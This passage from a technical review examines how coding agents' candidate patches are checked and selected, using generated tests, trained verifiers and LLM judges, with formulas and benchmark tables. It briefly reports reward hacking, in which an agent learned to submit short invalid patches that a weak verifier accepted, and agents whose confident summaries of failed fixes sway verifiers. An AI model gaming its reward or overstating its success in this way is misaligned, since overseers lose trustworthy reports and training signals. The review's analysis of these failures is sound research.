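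They also run the project's existing regression tests on every patch. Let $r_k$ be the regression score of patch $k$, and let $\text{Pass}(k, i)$ be 1 if the patch passes generated test $i$ and 0 if it fails. The test score is

$$s_k^{\text{test}} = \begin{cases} \sum_i \text{Pass}(k, i) & \text{if } r_k = \max_j r_j, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A patch's results on the generated tests therefore count only if its regression score matches the best among the candidates. If every patch fails some regression tests, the ones that fail the fewest are kept.

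### Tests that don't separate patches, and tests that mislead

A generated test helps only if right and wrong patches get different results on it. With $C$ for the right patches and $W$ for the wrong ones, Jain and colleagues say that test $i$ distinguishes the two groups if

$$\max_{k \in W} \text{Pass}(k, i) \neq \max_{k \in C} \text{Pass}(k, i).$$

Each maximum is 1 if at least one patch in the group passes. A test that passes a right patch and fails fifteen wrong ones therefore still counts as useless if it passes a sixteenth wrong patch. This strict standard suits selection, because even one wrong patch with a full score could be selected. It gets harder to meet as the number of candidates grows.

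For most tasks, fewer than 20% of the tests met this criterion. Many of the others passed on the original code, so they didn't reproduce the bug. Many more failed even on the developers' fix, mainly because the tests themselves crashed.

One published script shows how this happens and how hard it is to spot. The issue was that Django, a web framework, left the rejected value out of its error message for an invalid menu choice. Most of the tests in the script crash. The first is also badly written because it prints "Issue resolved" if the form accepts the invalid value without an error, so it would pass a patch that disabled validation altogether.

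The second fault is rarer and worse. Jain and colleagues call a test *toxic* if at least one wrong patch passes it and every right patch fails:

$$\max_{k \in W} \text{Pass}(k, i) > \max_{k \in C} \text{Pass}(k, i).$$

Most tasks had few or no toxic tests, but for a small group of tasks they made up as much as 10%. Even that share matters, because often only one test in ten separates the patches at all, and if that test is toxic, it decides the ranking. Toxic tests also satisfy the first formula, so the share of tests that separate patches in the right direction is even lower than the 20% figure suggests.

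### What the trained verifier reads

The trained verifier is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuned on 5,700 trajectories with equal numbers of successes and failures. It uses the YES/NO score from SWE-Gym. Because the score is continuous, it can rank patches that tie on the tests.

To find out what the score depends on, Jain and colleagues trained versions of the verifier on different inputs.

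| Input | Accuracy on single attempts | Best@26 |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory and final patch | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Trajectory thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Final patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

A verifier that reads only the patch recovers just 11% of the headroom, even though the patch alone determines whether the bug is fixed. Jain and colleagues conclude that the full verifier relies heavily on the agent's thoughts, the reasoning it writes between actions.

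The short label on the middle row doesn't make clear whether this verifier read only the agent's thoughts or the trajectory without them. If it read only the thoughts, they carry nearly all the useful information. If it read everything else, removing the thoughts reduced the number of solved tasks by only seven out of 500, and the useful information was mostly in the commands and their output. The paper's conclusion fits the first reading, but its description of the experiment, in which each version excludes some part of the trajectory, fits the second.

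Jain and colleagues also examined a failed repair of SymPy, an algebra library, that the verifier had accepted. They measured which passages the verifier gave the most attention (the weight a model gives to each part of its input) when producing its verdict. The two passages with the most attention were the agent's closing list of achievements, which included reproducing the issue and handling edge cases, and a remark that the fix worked. The output of the agent's own test script, which reported success, was also in the top four. This is a single example, and high attention to a passage doesn't prove that the passage changed the verdict.

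### Is a confident account evidence?

An agent's confident claim of success is some evidence that its attempt is right, but checking for the claim helps more with rejecting attempts than with choosing one. Suppose that 95% of right attempts and 70% of wrong ones end with such a claim. An attempt by this agent has a 34% chance of being right before we read anything. A confident claim would raise that to about 42%, while its absence, as when the agent runs out of turns or admits failure, would lower it to about 8%.

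Across 26 attempts at a task, the agent will usually claim many times, with confidence, that its patch works, so the claim is nearly useless for choosing among them. A verifier that still gives it weight will favor patches because the agent sounds confident.

The trajectory also contains better evidence than the agent's claims, such as a script that fails before the edit and passes after it. The environment produces those results, so the agent can't make them up. But the agent chooses what to test, and if it has misunderstood the bug, its script will probably contain the same misunderstanding, as in the SymPy case. Jain and colleagues don't report testing how much the claims affect the verifier's score, which researchers could do by rewriting only the commentary while keeping the patch and command output fixed.

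### Five patches under the combined rule

The combined rule keeps the $n$ patches with the highest trained scores and ranks them by tests. If $s_k^{\text{read}}$ is the trained score of patch $k$, the total is

$$s_k = s_k^{\text{test}} + \begin{cases} s_k^{\text{read}} & \text{if it is among the top } n, \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The test score is a whole number and the trained score lies between 0 and 1, so the trained score breaks ties but can't outweigh even one generated test. The regression filter runs after the top-$n$ cut so that it can't eliminate all the remaining patches.

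Here are five invented patches for the leap-day bug. Only the first is correct. Eight of the ten generated tests are sound, but two of those eight pass even on the unpatched parser. The ninth test wrongly requires the parser to accept 29 February 2100, and the tenth always crashes. The last three columns give each patch's rank, with $n = 3$ for the combined rule.

| Patch | Regression tests | Generated tests passed | Trained score | Tests alone | Trained verifier alone | Combined |
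|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Follows the calendar rules | All pass | 8 | 0.80 | 2 (tie) | 2 | **1** |
| 2. Accepts 29 February in every year divisible by four | All pass | 9 | 0.35 | **1** | 4 | Cut |
| 3. Handles leap days but changes how dates print | One fails | 8 | 0.91 | 5 | **1** | 3 |
| 4. Handles leap days but also accepts 30 February | All pass | 8 | 0.60 | 2 (tie) | 3 | 2 |
| 5. Edits the wrong function | All pass | 2 | 0.20 | 4 | 5 | Cut |

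Tests alone select patch 2, because the toxic test gives it an extra point. The trained verifier alone selects patch 3, perhaps because its trajectory ends with a confident summary. Under the combined rule, the top-$n$ cut removes patch 2, the regression filter removes patch 3, and the trained score is used to choose between patches 1 and 4.

The rule can also fail. If the trained verifier had scored patch 1 at 0.30, the cut would have removed the only correct patch, and no test result could have restored it.

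### Which parts of the combination matter

The ablations start from the trained verifier and add tests in different ways.

| Used with the trained verifier | Best@26 |
|---|---|
| No tests | 42.8% |
| Regression tests only | 47.4% |
| Regression tests and Agentless's generated tests | 48.8% |
| Regression tests and the testing agent's tests, no top-$n$ cut | 49.8% |
| Regression tests and the testing agent's tests, with the cut | 51.0% |

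More than half of the gain comes from running the project's existing tests. This requires no trained model or extra model-generated text, so a developer should probably try it first.

The testing agent's tests add 3.6 points to this, while the tests from Agentless, an earlier system, add 1.4. Jain and colleagues attribute the difference to the testing agent exploring the repository, which Agentless doesn't do when it writes tests. Exploration could explain part of the difference, but different models wrote the two sets of tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

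Removing the top-$n$ cut lowers the score by 1.2 points, or six tasks out of 500. Jain and colleagues suggest that the cut protects against toxic tests, as it does in the invented example, but a difference this small could also be luck.

Extra computation raised the combined score more when spent on writing tests than on repair attempts. Going from 16 repair attempts to 21 raised the score from 47.6% to 48.4%. Keeping 16 attempts and running the testing agent five more times raised it to 49.3%, and test-writing runs usually take less computation than repair runs. This makes sense if ties between patches are the main problem. Another repair attempt may add a correct patch, but it may also add a wrong one that scores the same on the existing tests, whereas more tests may separate the patches already there.

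### From Agentless to Anthropic's parallel attempts

R2E-Gym's test-based method for choosing patches is adapted from *Agentless*. In that paper, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked whether software repair needs an agent at all and built a fixed pipeline that finds the code to change, writes several patches, then validates them. It solved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite at $0.70 per issue, the best result among open-source systems at the time.

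Agentless generates 40 patches per issue, according to *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025). To choose among them, it first runs the project's tests on the original code and keeps the tests that pass. A language model then drops some of these tests, because a correct fix may change behavior that an old test enforces. The filter discards good patches if the model drops too few tests and lets regressions through if it drops too many. Agentless also samples several tests meant to reproduce the bug, runs them on the original code and keeps the best one. It ranks the patches with both kinds of test and picks one by majority vote.

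*Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* selects a small set of relevant regression tests and gives them to the agent as a tool to run while it is still working on the repair, rather than only after the patches are finished.

Later systems replaced the vote. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes how Augment Agent, which solved 70.4% of SWE-bench Verified, showed OpenAI's o1 model the issue and all the candidate patches and asked it for the majority solution. TRAE, a coding agent that reached 75.2%, copied this method but dropped it when results got worse with more candidates. It now starts by grouping patches that have the same code structure, ignoring layout, and counting the groups. In TRAE's own account of an earlier version, three different models write the patches to make them more varied, and a regression filter modelled on Agentless screens them before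 the selector runs.

Anthropic used a similar sequence for its 2025 results. It reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over ten trials without selection. The model scored 82% in a separate "high compute" setting. According to the trade magazine R&D World, Anthropic sampled several attempts in that setting, discarded patches that broke visible regression tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose from the rest.

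Selection therefore added about 4.8 points, or 24 tasks. This is much less than the 16.6 points in R2E-Gym, but Claude left far fewer tasks unsolved. Pass@k can't exceed 100%, so selection recovered at least 21% of the headroom, and possibly much more. The summary describes no separate stage for generated tests, but the prompt behind the 77.2% result included an instruction to write tests before attempting a fix, so Claude may have done some of the test-writing during the repair attempt.

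These figures are harder to interpret than R2E-Gym's because outsiders can't examine the scoring model. Anthropic had also used a scoring model for Claude 4 earlier in 2025, on SWE-bench and three other benchmarks. The Interconnects newsletter article *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* calls the presentation of those results arguably misleading, since users couldn't use the version that earned the higher scores.

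### When checking costs more than repairing

By 2026, the R2E-Gym rule had become a four-stage sequence in open agents. A trained verifier reads and scores every attempt and keeps half. Regression tests and then generated tests eliminate more, and the verifier's stored scores decide among those that remain. Han, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LatentSift*, measured how many tokens this uses for the DeepSWE-Preview agent. Sixteen repair attempts used about 850,000 tokens per task, and choosing among them used more than a million, most of them for the verifier to read the sixteen long trajectories.

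LatentSift replaces that first reading. As a model processes text, it computes *hidden states*, lists of numbers that represent the text so far. Han and colleagues saved these states from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed training trajectories. For each step $t$ of a new attempt, they find the distance $d_t^{+}$ to the nearest state from a success and the distance $d_t^{-}$ to the nearest state from a failure, and compute

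$$q = \frac{\sum_t t\,(d_t^{-} - d_t^{+})}{\sum_t t}.$$

A high $q$ means the attempt resembles past successes more than past failures, with later steps counting more. They compute $q$ separately for the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the environment's responses, rank the attempts on each, and take each attempt's lowest rank. They average that rank with the rank from a small trained scorer and keep the top half of the attempts. The trained verifier then reads only the attempts that remain after the tests, about four per task.

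| Agent | Best@16, original sequence | Best@16, LatentSift | Checking tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview | 59.3% | 60.1% | 1,035,000 → 392,000 |
| R2E-Gym's 32B agent | 46.6% | 47.7% | 600,000 → 305,000 |
| CWM | 54.2% | 54.2% | 930,000 → 467,000 |

The 46.6% in the second row comes from Han and colleagues' rerun of R2E-Gym's own method, for which Jain and colleagues had reported 49.4% with sixteen attempts. The rerun used new attempts and only one set of tests per task, which may explain the lower score. When Han and colleagues replaced R2E-Gym's verifier with the one from DeepSWE-Preview, the score on the same candidates rose to 49.7%. The replacement was built for another agent, but it may have done better because it started from a newer base model. In SWE-Gym, by contrast, a verifier trained only on other models' attempts had barely helped.

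LatentSift clearly saves tokens, but the hidden states may be only partly responsible. The first stage is easy because it only has to leave one right patch in the surviving half. On DeepSWE-Preview, LatentSift did so for 97.7% of the tasks that had a right patch, the trained verifier for 97.4%, and a random choice for 93.2%. Han and colleagues also tried keeping the half with the fewest steps, which scored 58.4% on DeepSWE-Preview, clearly below LatentSift, but 47.6% on R2E-Gym's agent, only 0.1 percentage points below it. Counting steps needs no saved trajectories and no access to the model's internals, so a more elaborate first-stage filter should have to beat it.

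## SWE-RM: why a verifier that selects well can train badly

Pan and colleagues and Jain and colleagues judged their trained verifiers by how well they picked one patch from several. A verifier's scores can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning or as a cutoff for accepting training trajectories. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) showed that two verifiers can select almost equally well but produce very different results when used as rewards. They trained two verifiers that read a software-repair attempt and score it without running tests. Choosing among attempts with verifier A raised an agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 4.7 points, and choosing with verifier B raised it by 4.5. When the scores became rewards, the model trained with A improved steadily, while training with B was unstable and eventually collapsed.

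### Two properties that selection mostly ignores

Candidate selection uses only the highest score for each task, whereas in reinforcement learning every attempt's score affects the update. Shum and colleagues, who sample 16 attempts per problem, therefore measure two more properties of a verifier.

*AUC* (area under the curve) measures how well the scores separate right attempts from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right attempt $\tau^{+}$ has a higher score $s$ than a randomly chosen wrong attempt $\tau^{-}$, with ties counting half:

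$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(\tau^{+}) > s(\tau^{-})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(s(\tau^{+}) = s(\tau^{-})\big).$$

Scores unrelated to correctness give 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures whether a score of 0.8 really means an 80% chance of being right. To calculate it, researchers sort $n$ attempts into ten bins $B_m$ by score. They compare each bin's average score, $\text{conf}(B_m)$, with the share of its attempts that are right, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, and average the gaps:

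$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Suppose a verifier gives 40 of 100 attempts a score of 0.9, but only 24 of them are right, and gives the other 60 a score of 0.2, and 12 of them are right. The gap between the score and the fraction correct is 0.3 in the first bin and zero in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

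Selection doesn't fully depend on classification accuracy or calibration. It only requires a right attempt to score highest, and halving every score would leave the same attempt on top. An acceptance threshold depends on both, because wrong attempts that score above it enter the training set, and the developer can't predict how many will do so unless the scores are calibrated.

For rewards, Shum and colleagues compare two policy gradients, where $c(\tau)$ is 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one:

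$$\mathbb{E}\big[s(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big] \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The model is trained with a gradient computed from the verifier's scores, but ideally it would be trained with one computed from whether each attempt is actually correct. Whenever a wrong attempt outscores a right one, the verifier's gradient gives the wrong attempt more weight, so a low AUC means many misdirected updates. SWE-RM also claims that the two gradients are equal when the scores are perfectly calibrated, but this isn't true in general. If the model succeeds 30% of the time and the verifier gives every attempt a score of 0.3, the verifier is perfectly calibrated. But a constant reward has an expected gradient of zero, so the model learns nothing.

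SWE-RM uses GSPO for training, which weakens the case for calibration further because GSPO, like GRPO, normalizes rewards within each task. A verifier that overrates every attempt by 0.2 has a large calibration error but gives exactly the same training signal as it would without that offset, because the signal depends on the order and relative spacing of the scores within each task.

### What could have caused the collapse

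Verifier A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its ECE was about a third as large. Both learned from 20,000 trajectories. A's data contained two successes for every failure and came from several agents and task collections. B's contained four failures for every success, all from one task collection and from a model other than the one B would score. The comparison shows that verifiers with equal selection gains can produce different training results. Because A and B differed in both AUC and ECE, it can't establish whether A's better training results came from one of these differences or from something else.

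Another possibility is that the model learned to exploit B's mistakes. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case with a verifier that predicts test results without running the tests. A version that reasons step by step before its verdict was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 57.8% for a version that doesn't. When the version without reasoning provided the reward, the agent's attempts became drastically shorter after about 20 training steps, because it had learned to submit short, invalid patches that the verifier accepted. Training with the reasoning version stayed stable. Measuring AUC and ECE before training may not reveal this kind of weakness, because the attempts being scored come from an agent that hasn't yet learned to exploit it.

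### What the training data changed

The final verifier, SWE-RM, uses the same kind of YES/NO score as SWE-Gym's verifier. It has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token, and was trained on about 100,000 trajectories, compared with 2,636 for SWE-Gym's verifier. Shum and colleagues chose its training data by testing smaller variations on two agents, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max, with 32 attempts at each task.

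Selection generally improved with more candidates when the verifier was trained on more than 20,000 trajectories, but sometimes got worse when it was trained on fewer than 5,000. Each added candidate is another chance for a wrong attempt to get an unusually high score, and one such attempt is enough to make the selection wrong. If this happens to 2% of wrong attempts, the chance of at least one is 8% among four wrong attempts and 48% among 32. Going from 25,000 to 100,000 trajectories improved selection only slightly, but the verifier separated right from wrong attempts more clearly. Calibration also improved with more training data. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.481 with 500 trajectories, about seven times the figure with 100,000.

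The ratio of successes to failures had a large effect on calibration and little effect on selection.

| Successes : failures in training | ECE, Flash | Best@32, Flash | ECE, Max | Best@32, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.080 | 62.0% | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.132 | 60.8% | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.235 | 61.0% | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.185 | 61.6% | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.349 | 60.2% | 0.541 | 70.6% |

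Much of the calibration error probably comes from the mismatch between the training ratio and the agent's actual success rate. A verifier trained on eight failures for every success learns to give low scores, but Max succeeds about twice as often as it fails. The odds correction for SWE-Gym's balanced data also works here. Max's odds of success (2 to 1) are 16 times the training odds (1 to 8), so the correction multiplies the odds for each score by 16, and a score of 0.2 (odds of 1 to 4) becomes 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1). This may take less work than collecting more successes. The mismatch can't explain all of the error, since the error doesn't rise steadily from row to row.

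Shum and colleagues also compared verifiers trained on the agent's own attempts, on Claude Sonnet 4's attempts, and on a mixture of the two. The mixture raised AUC by about 0.02 on both agents. The verifier trained on it selected best for Flash (59.6%, against 58.6% and 58.2%) but worst for Max (70.2%, against 71.0% and 70.6%), so the mixture's effect on selection is unclear. Unlike in SWE-Gym, training on a stronger model's attempts alone was enough to raise Flash well above its single-attempt score of 51.6%, perhaps because newer agents' failures are more like Claude's.

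Context length mattered more than any of these choices. The table shows how many of Max's attempts fit within each limit.

| Verifier's context (tokens) | Attempts it can score | Best@32 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

At 16,000 tokens, the verifier can score only one attempt in 200, so the choice is nearly random and best@32 is close to Max's average of 67.0%. The improvement down to the last row therefore comes largely from the verifier being able to read more of the attempts. The step from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens is harder to explain, because it lets the verifier score only another 0.5% of the attempts but adds seven solved tasks. Some of that gain could be luck.

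### Better selection and better training

Choosing among 32 attempts, SWE-RM raised Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% and Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. It then served as a reward for a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B agent, in combination with tests:

$$r(\tau) = s(\tau) + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the tests pass,} \\ 0 & \text{if they fail,} \\ -0.5 & \text{if the agent does not finish.} \end{cases}$$

Since $s$ lies between 0 and 1, a failing attempt can never receive a higher reward than a passing one, so the score only affects the ranking among attempts with the same test result. This lets the model learn even when all 16 attempts fail, a case in which rewards from tests alone may all be equal and produce no update. The risk comes from GSPO dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. If 16 failed attempts score between 0.04 and 0.06, the division turns these small differences into full-sized updates,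 whether or not they reflect better work.

The combined reward brought the agent to 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone, and led by 1.5 to 2.5 points on four other benchmarks. With SWE-RM alone, the agent learned faster at first but levelled off lower than with the combination, and on the other benchmarks it did about as well as with tests alone. Training with a poorly calibrated verifier that had similar selection performance gave far worse results, such as 15.0% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 30.0% for tests alone. But that verifier also had a lower AUC and was trained on only 5,000 trajectories, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of calibration either.

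The three-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is 15 tasks. The consistent lead across benchmarks makes a real improvement plausible, but all five results come from the same trained models, so they don't show how much the results would vary with a second training run.

### When AUC measures the difficulty of the task

Comparisons with older verifiers cast doubt on whether AUC distinguishes good verifiers from bad ones. It would need to do so to explain why some verifiers train well.

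| Verifier | AUC, Flash | Best@32, Flash | AUC, Max | Best@32, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single attempt) | – | 51.6% | – | 67.0% |
| SWE-Gym | 0.776 | 51.2% | 0.752 | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE | 0.758 | 53.2% | 0.740 | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | 0.783 | 62.0% | 0.768 | 74.6% |

SWE-Gym's verifier has almost the same AUC as SWE-RM on both agents, but using it to pick an attempt is no better than picking one at random. On Max it does slightly worse than random, though a difference of eight tasks could be due to chance.

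The likely reason is that Shum and colleagues calculate AUC over all 16,000 attempts together. Most of the pairs compared are a correct attempt at one task and an incorrect attempt at another. A verifier can order these pairs well just by recognizing which task is easier, which doesn't help it choose among attempts at the same task.

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each of two tasks and gets nine right on the easy task and one right on the hard task. One verifier scores attempts only by how easy the task is. Another ranks correct attempts above wrong ones within each task, but gives higher scores to attempts at the hard task than to attempts at the easy one.

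| Verifier | Scores on the easy task | Scores on the hard task | AUC | ECE | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes the easier task | All 0.9 | All 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 | 50% |
| Orders attempts within each task | Right 0.3, wrong 0.2 | Right 0.9, wrong 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 100% |

The first AUC covers 100 pairs, each matching one of the ten right attempts with one of the ten wrong ones. In 81 pairs, a right attempt at the easy task scores higher than a wrong attempt at the hard one. In another 18, both attempts are at the same task and tie, so each pair counts as half. In the last pair, the right attempt at the hard task scores lower than the wrong attempt at the easy one, so the pair counts as zero. The AUC is therefore (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90.

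This verifier has a high AUC and perfect calibration, but it selects at chance. It would also be useless as a GRPO or GSPO reward, because every attempt at a task gets the same score, so every difference from the mean is zero. The other verifier scores very poorly on both measures, yet within each task it always selects a right attempt and rewards right attempts more than wrong ones. It would fail only if used with an acceptance threshold, since any cutoff that admits the right attempts at the easy task also admits the wrong ones at the hard task.

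The real benchmark is much more lopsided than this example. With 500 tasks and 32 attempts at each, at most about 0.2% of Max's right-wrong pairs come from the same task, so the pooled AUC barely measures the comparisons that selection and GSPO depend on. A better measure would be the average of the AUCs calculated separately for each task that has both right and wrong attempts. In the example, that average would be 0.5 for the first verifier and 1 for the second.

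Context length is another reason for SWE-Gym's poor result. Its verifier accepts at most 32,000 tokens, and only an eighth of Max's attempts fit within that limit. A SWE-RM variant with the same limit reached only 67.4%. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the DeepSWE verifier accepts up to 76,000 tokens, enough for most attempts, and its selections also scored below Max's average.

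### Dockerless: exploring the code before the verdict

SWE-RM reads only the attempt. A verifier used to label training data can also read the original developers' fix, which usually comes with each training task. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses that fix to judge patches without building a working copy of each project, a step that took a lot of labor in SWE-Gym.

Their verifier, based on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, first reads the issue and the developers' patch and writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect or what else it might break. For each question, a sub-agent searches the repository with read-only commands and returns the relevant code. The verifier then scores the new patch by comparing it with the developers' patch, using the code the sub-agents found.

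In one case, an agent fixed a color problem in the plotting library Matplotlib with different code from the developers', and its patch passed the tests. Dockerless scored the patch 0.996 after its sub-agents confirmed that it covered both axes, while the DeepSWE verifier scored it 0.035.

Zeng and colleagues trained the verifier by rejection fine-tuning. A stronger model, GLM-5, carried out the whole procedure on patches with known test results, and they kept the records whose verdicts matched those results. They say this teaches the verifier to reason soundly rather than match by luck. But there are only two possible verdicts, so if GLM-5 guesses, it will often be right, and its poor reasoning will enter the training data.

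On 500 attempts from SWE-bench Verified, half of them correct, Dockerless reached an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for the DeepSWE verifier. Exploration explains little of that lead, since Dockerless scored 0.78 with no questions. Access to the developers' patch probably matters more. GPT-5.4 reached 0.76 with a simple prompt and that patch, whereas the older verifiers were given only the attempt.

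The training results compare Dockerless with real tests more directly. The first filter keeps the 4,000 highest-scoring of 16,000 trajectories, and the last three rows show results for the model trained on those 4,000 after reinforcement learning.

| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 41.3% | 32.3% |
| All 16,000 trajectories | 58.8% | 41.3% | 31.9% |
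| 4,000 at random | 58.2% | 44.3% | 32.0% |
| 4,000 chosen by Dockerless | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| 4,000 from real environments | 60.0% | 48.3% | 33.9% |
| + reinforcement learning, DeepSWE verifier | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
| + reinforcement learning, Dockerless | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| + reinforcement learning, real tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

Dockerless stays within about a point of real tests after reinforcement learning and clearly beats a random filter of the same size. The DeepSWE verifier produced no improvement but no collapse either, so a weak verifier can simply fail to help. These runs lasted only 50 steps, so longer ones might have ended differently.

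The averages obscure a weakness with compiled languages. The model fine-tuned on trajectories from real environments scored 7.0 points higher on Rust tasks and 13.3 points higher on C tasks. Zeng and colleagues suggest that agents in those environments could learn from compiler errors.

Dockerless saves the work of setting up environments but doesn't make scoring faster. It took about 180 seconds to score each attempt, the longest of the three rewards, while the fastest took 41 seconds. An average attempt took 2,308 seconds, so scoring with Dockerless was only 7.2% of the total time.

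### Simulated test reports

Sun and colleagues also give their verifier the developers' patch, and they add the hidden tests. The verifier writes the report it expects from a test run, without running the tests, then decides whether the candidate patch passes. The 32-billion-parameter version agreed with real test results 75.4% of the time, and the 72-billion-parameter version 77.0%. GLM-4.7, a general model without this training, reached 76.8%.

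The verifier was accurate enough to filter training data. A model fine-tuned on 5,700 trajectories from the simulated system solved 52.2% of SWE-bench Verified, while one fine-tuned on as many trajectories from real environments solved 51.4%. To select among candidate patches, the verifier writes three reports on each patch and averages their verdicts. Using it to choose among eight attempts raised an agent's score from 55.0% to 68.2%, compared with 59.4% using R2E-Gym's verifier.

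Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, applied the method to a stronger agent. It raised the agent's score from 61.4% to 70.8%, closing 64% of the gap to its pass@8 of 76.2%. They also measured how well the simulated verdicts match real ones. They report 77.59% accuracy and 71.64% precision in the text, but swap the two figures in the table. The table is more likely to be right because, with the reported recall of 71.40%, its figures imply that about 58% of the attempts were correct, which is close to what these agents achieve, while the text's figures would imply 39%.

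The method uses hidden tests, which don't exist for a new bug, so these selection results don't carry over to one. For the same reason, comparing the method with verifiers that read only the attempt is unfair. A developer who has the tests and a working environment can run them and reach the full 76.2%. The simulation is useful where tests exist but the project is hard to run, though choosing among eight patches still takes 24 simulated reports from a large model.

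### Scores from the agent's own hidden states

LatentSift, the hidden-state filter tested on R2E-Gym's selection sequence, works without the developers' patch or hidden tests. Han and colleagues rank its scores only among attempts at the same task. This avoids giving a filter credit for recognizing easy tasks, but it also means the scores can't be used with a fixed acceptance threshold.

LatentSift reduces the tokens needed to check attempts, but it doesn't replace tests. Checking DeepSWE-Preview's sixteen attempts still takes about 392,000 tokens, including about 211,000 for writing tests. With only four attempts, the full sequence solved slightly fewer tasks using LatentSift (53.5%) than using the trained verifier in its place (54.0%). Developers also need access to the model's internals to use LatentSift, which rules out most commercial models.

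Past failures were more useful to the filter than past successes. When Han and colleagues measured only the distance to failed attempts, DeepSWE-Preview's best@16 was 59.9%, almost the same as when they used both distances. With only the distance to successful attempts, it fell to 58.1%. R2E-Gym's agent scored 47.3% with failures alone and 44.2% with successes alone. A developer who discards failed trajectories after rejection fine-tuning may therefore be losing the more useful data for a verifier.

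## LLM-as-a-Verifier: ranking trajectories with an untrained model

Training a verifier takes thousands of labelled trajectories, and the verifier may still rank a new agent's attempts badly. An LLM judge needs only a model and a prompt, but it usually gives one coarse score, so many attempts tie. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) use Gemini 2.5 Flash without further training. They change how they read its scores and how they choose which attempts to compare.

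### Reading the whole score distribution

When a model rates an attempt from 1 to 5, it assigns each possible score a probability and usually prints the most likely one. Suppose it assigns one attempt a probability of 0.9 for a 5 and 0.1 for a 4, and another attempt 0.6 for a 5 and 0.4 for a 4. It prints 5 for both. Their expected scores, which weight each possible score by its probability, are 4.9 and 4.6, so the first attempt ranks higher.

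Kwok and colleagues average this expected score over several criteria and repeats:

$$s_{c,k} = \sum_{g} \phi(v_g)\, p_{c,k}(v_g), \qquad R = \frac{1}{CK}\sum_{c,\,k} s_{c,k}.$$

Here $p_{c,k}(v_g)$ is the probability of score level $v_g$ for criterion $c$ on repeat $k$, $\phi$ turns the level into a number, and $s_{c,k}$ is the expected score from one evaluation. The attempt's final score $R$ is the average of $s_{c,k}$ over all $C$ criteria and $K$ repeats. The main experiments use 20 levels, eight repeats and three criteria: whether the attempt meets every requirement, whether its output has the expected format, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure.

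The model scores two attempts in the same prompt, so each score can depend on the other attempt, though the formula doesn't show this. That dependence is acceptable for ranking, but it makes a fixed score threshold risky for selecting training data.

### Two attempts at a database query

One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 asks the agent to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. Two attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 both produced a faster query. In the correct attempt, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. In the other, it gave up before the original query finished, ran that query on a copy of the database with added indexes, and compared the new query's output with that result. Indexes can change the order of tied rows, and therefore which rows fall within the query's 500-row limit. This made the comparison unreliable, and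 the new query failed the hidden test.

Gemini's reasoning identified the flaw but described it as minor. Kwok and colleagues scored the pair 100 times with each method.

| Score | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Wrong attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Breaking the 88 ties at random would give about 56 correct choices. The expected score gets 13 more right than that with five levels and 21 more with twenty. But the printed score never put the wrong attempt first, so it may be the better choice for a developer who can run another check on tied attempts.

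For a pair like this, the majority of nine trials would be right 97% of the time if the trials were independent and each had a 77% chance of being right. Across many Terminal-Bench pairs, however, going from one evaluation to sixteen raised the share of correctly ranked pairs only from 74.7% to 77.5%. The model probably makes the same mistake every time on most of the pairs it still ranks incorrectly. Using all three criteria together gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one alone.

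### How much of the gain comes from ties

Kwok and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the right attempt scores strictly higher, so every tie counts as an error. In practice, a developer would break ties at random and be right half the time.

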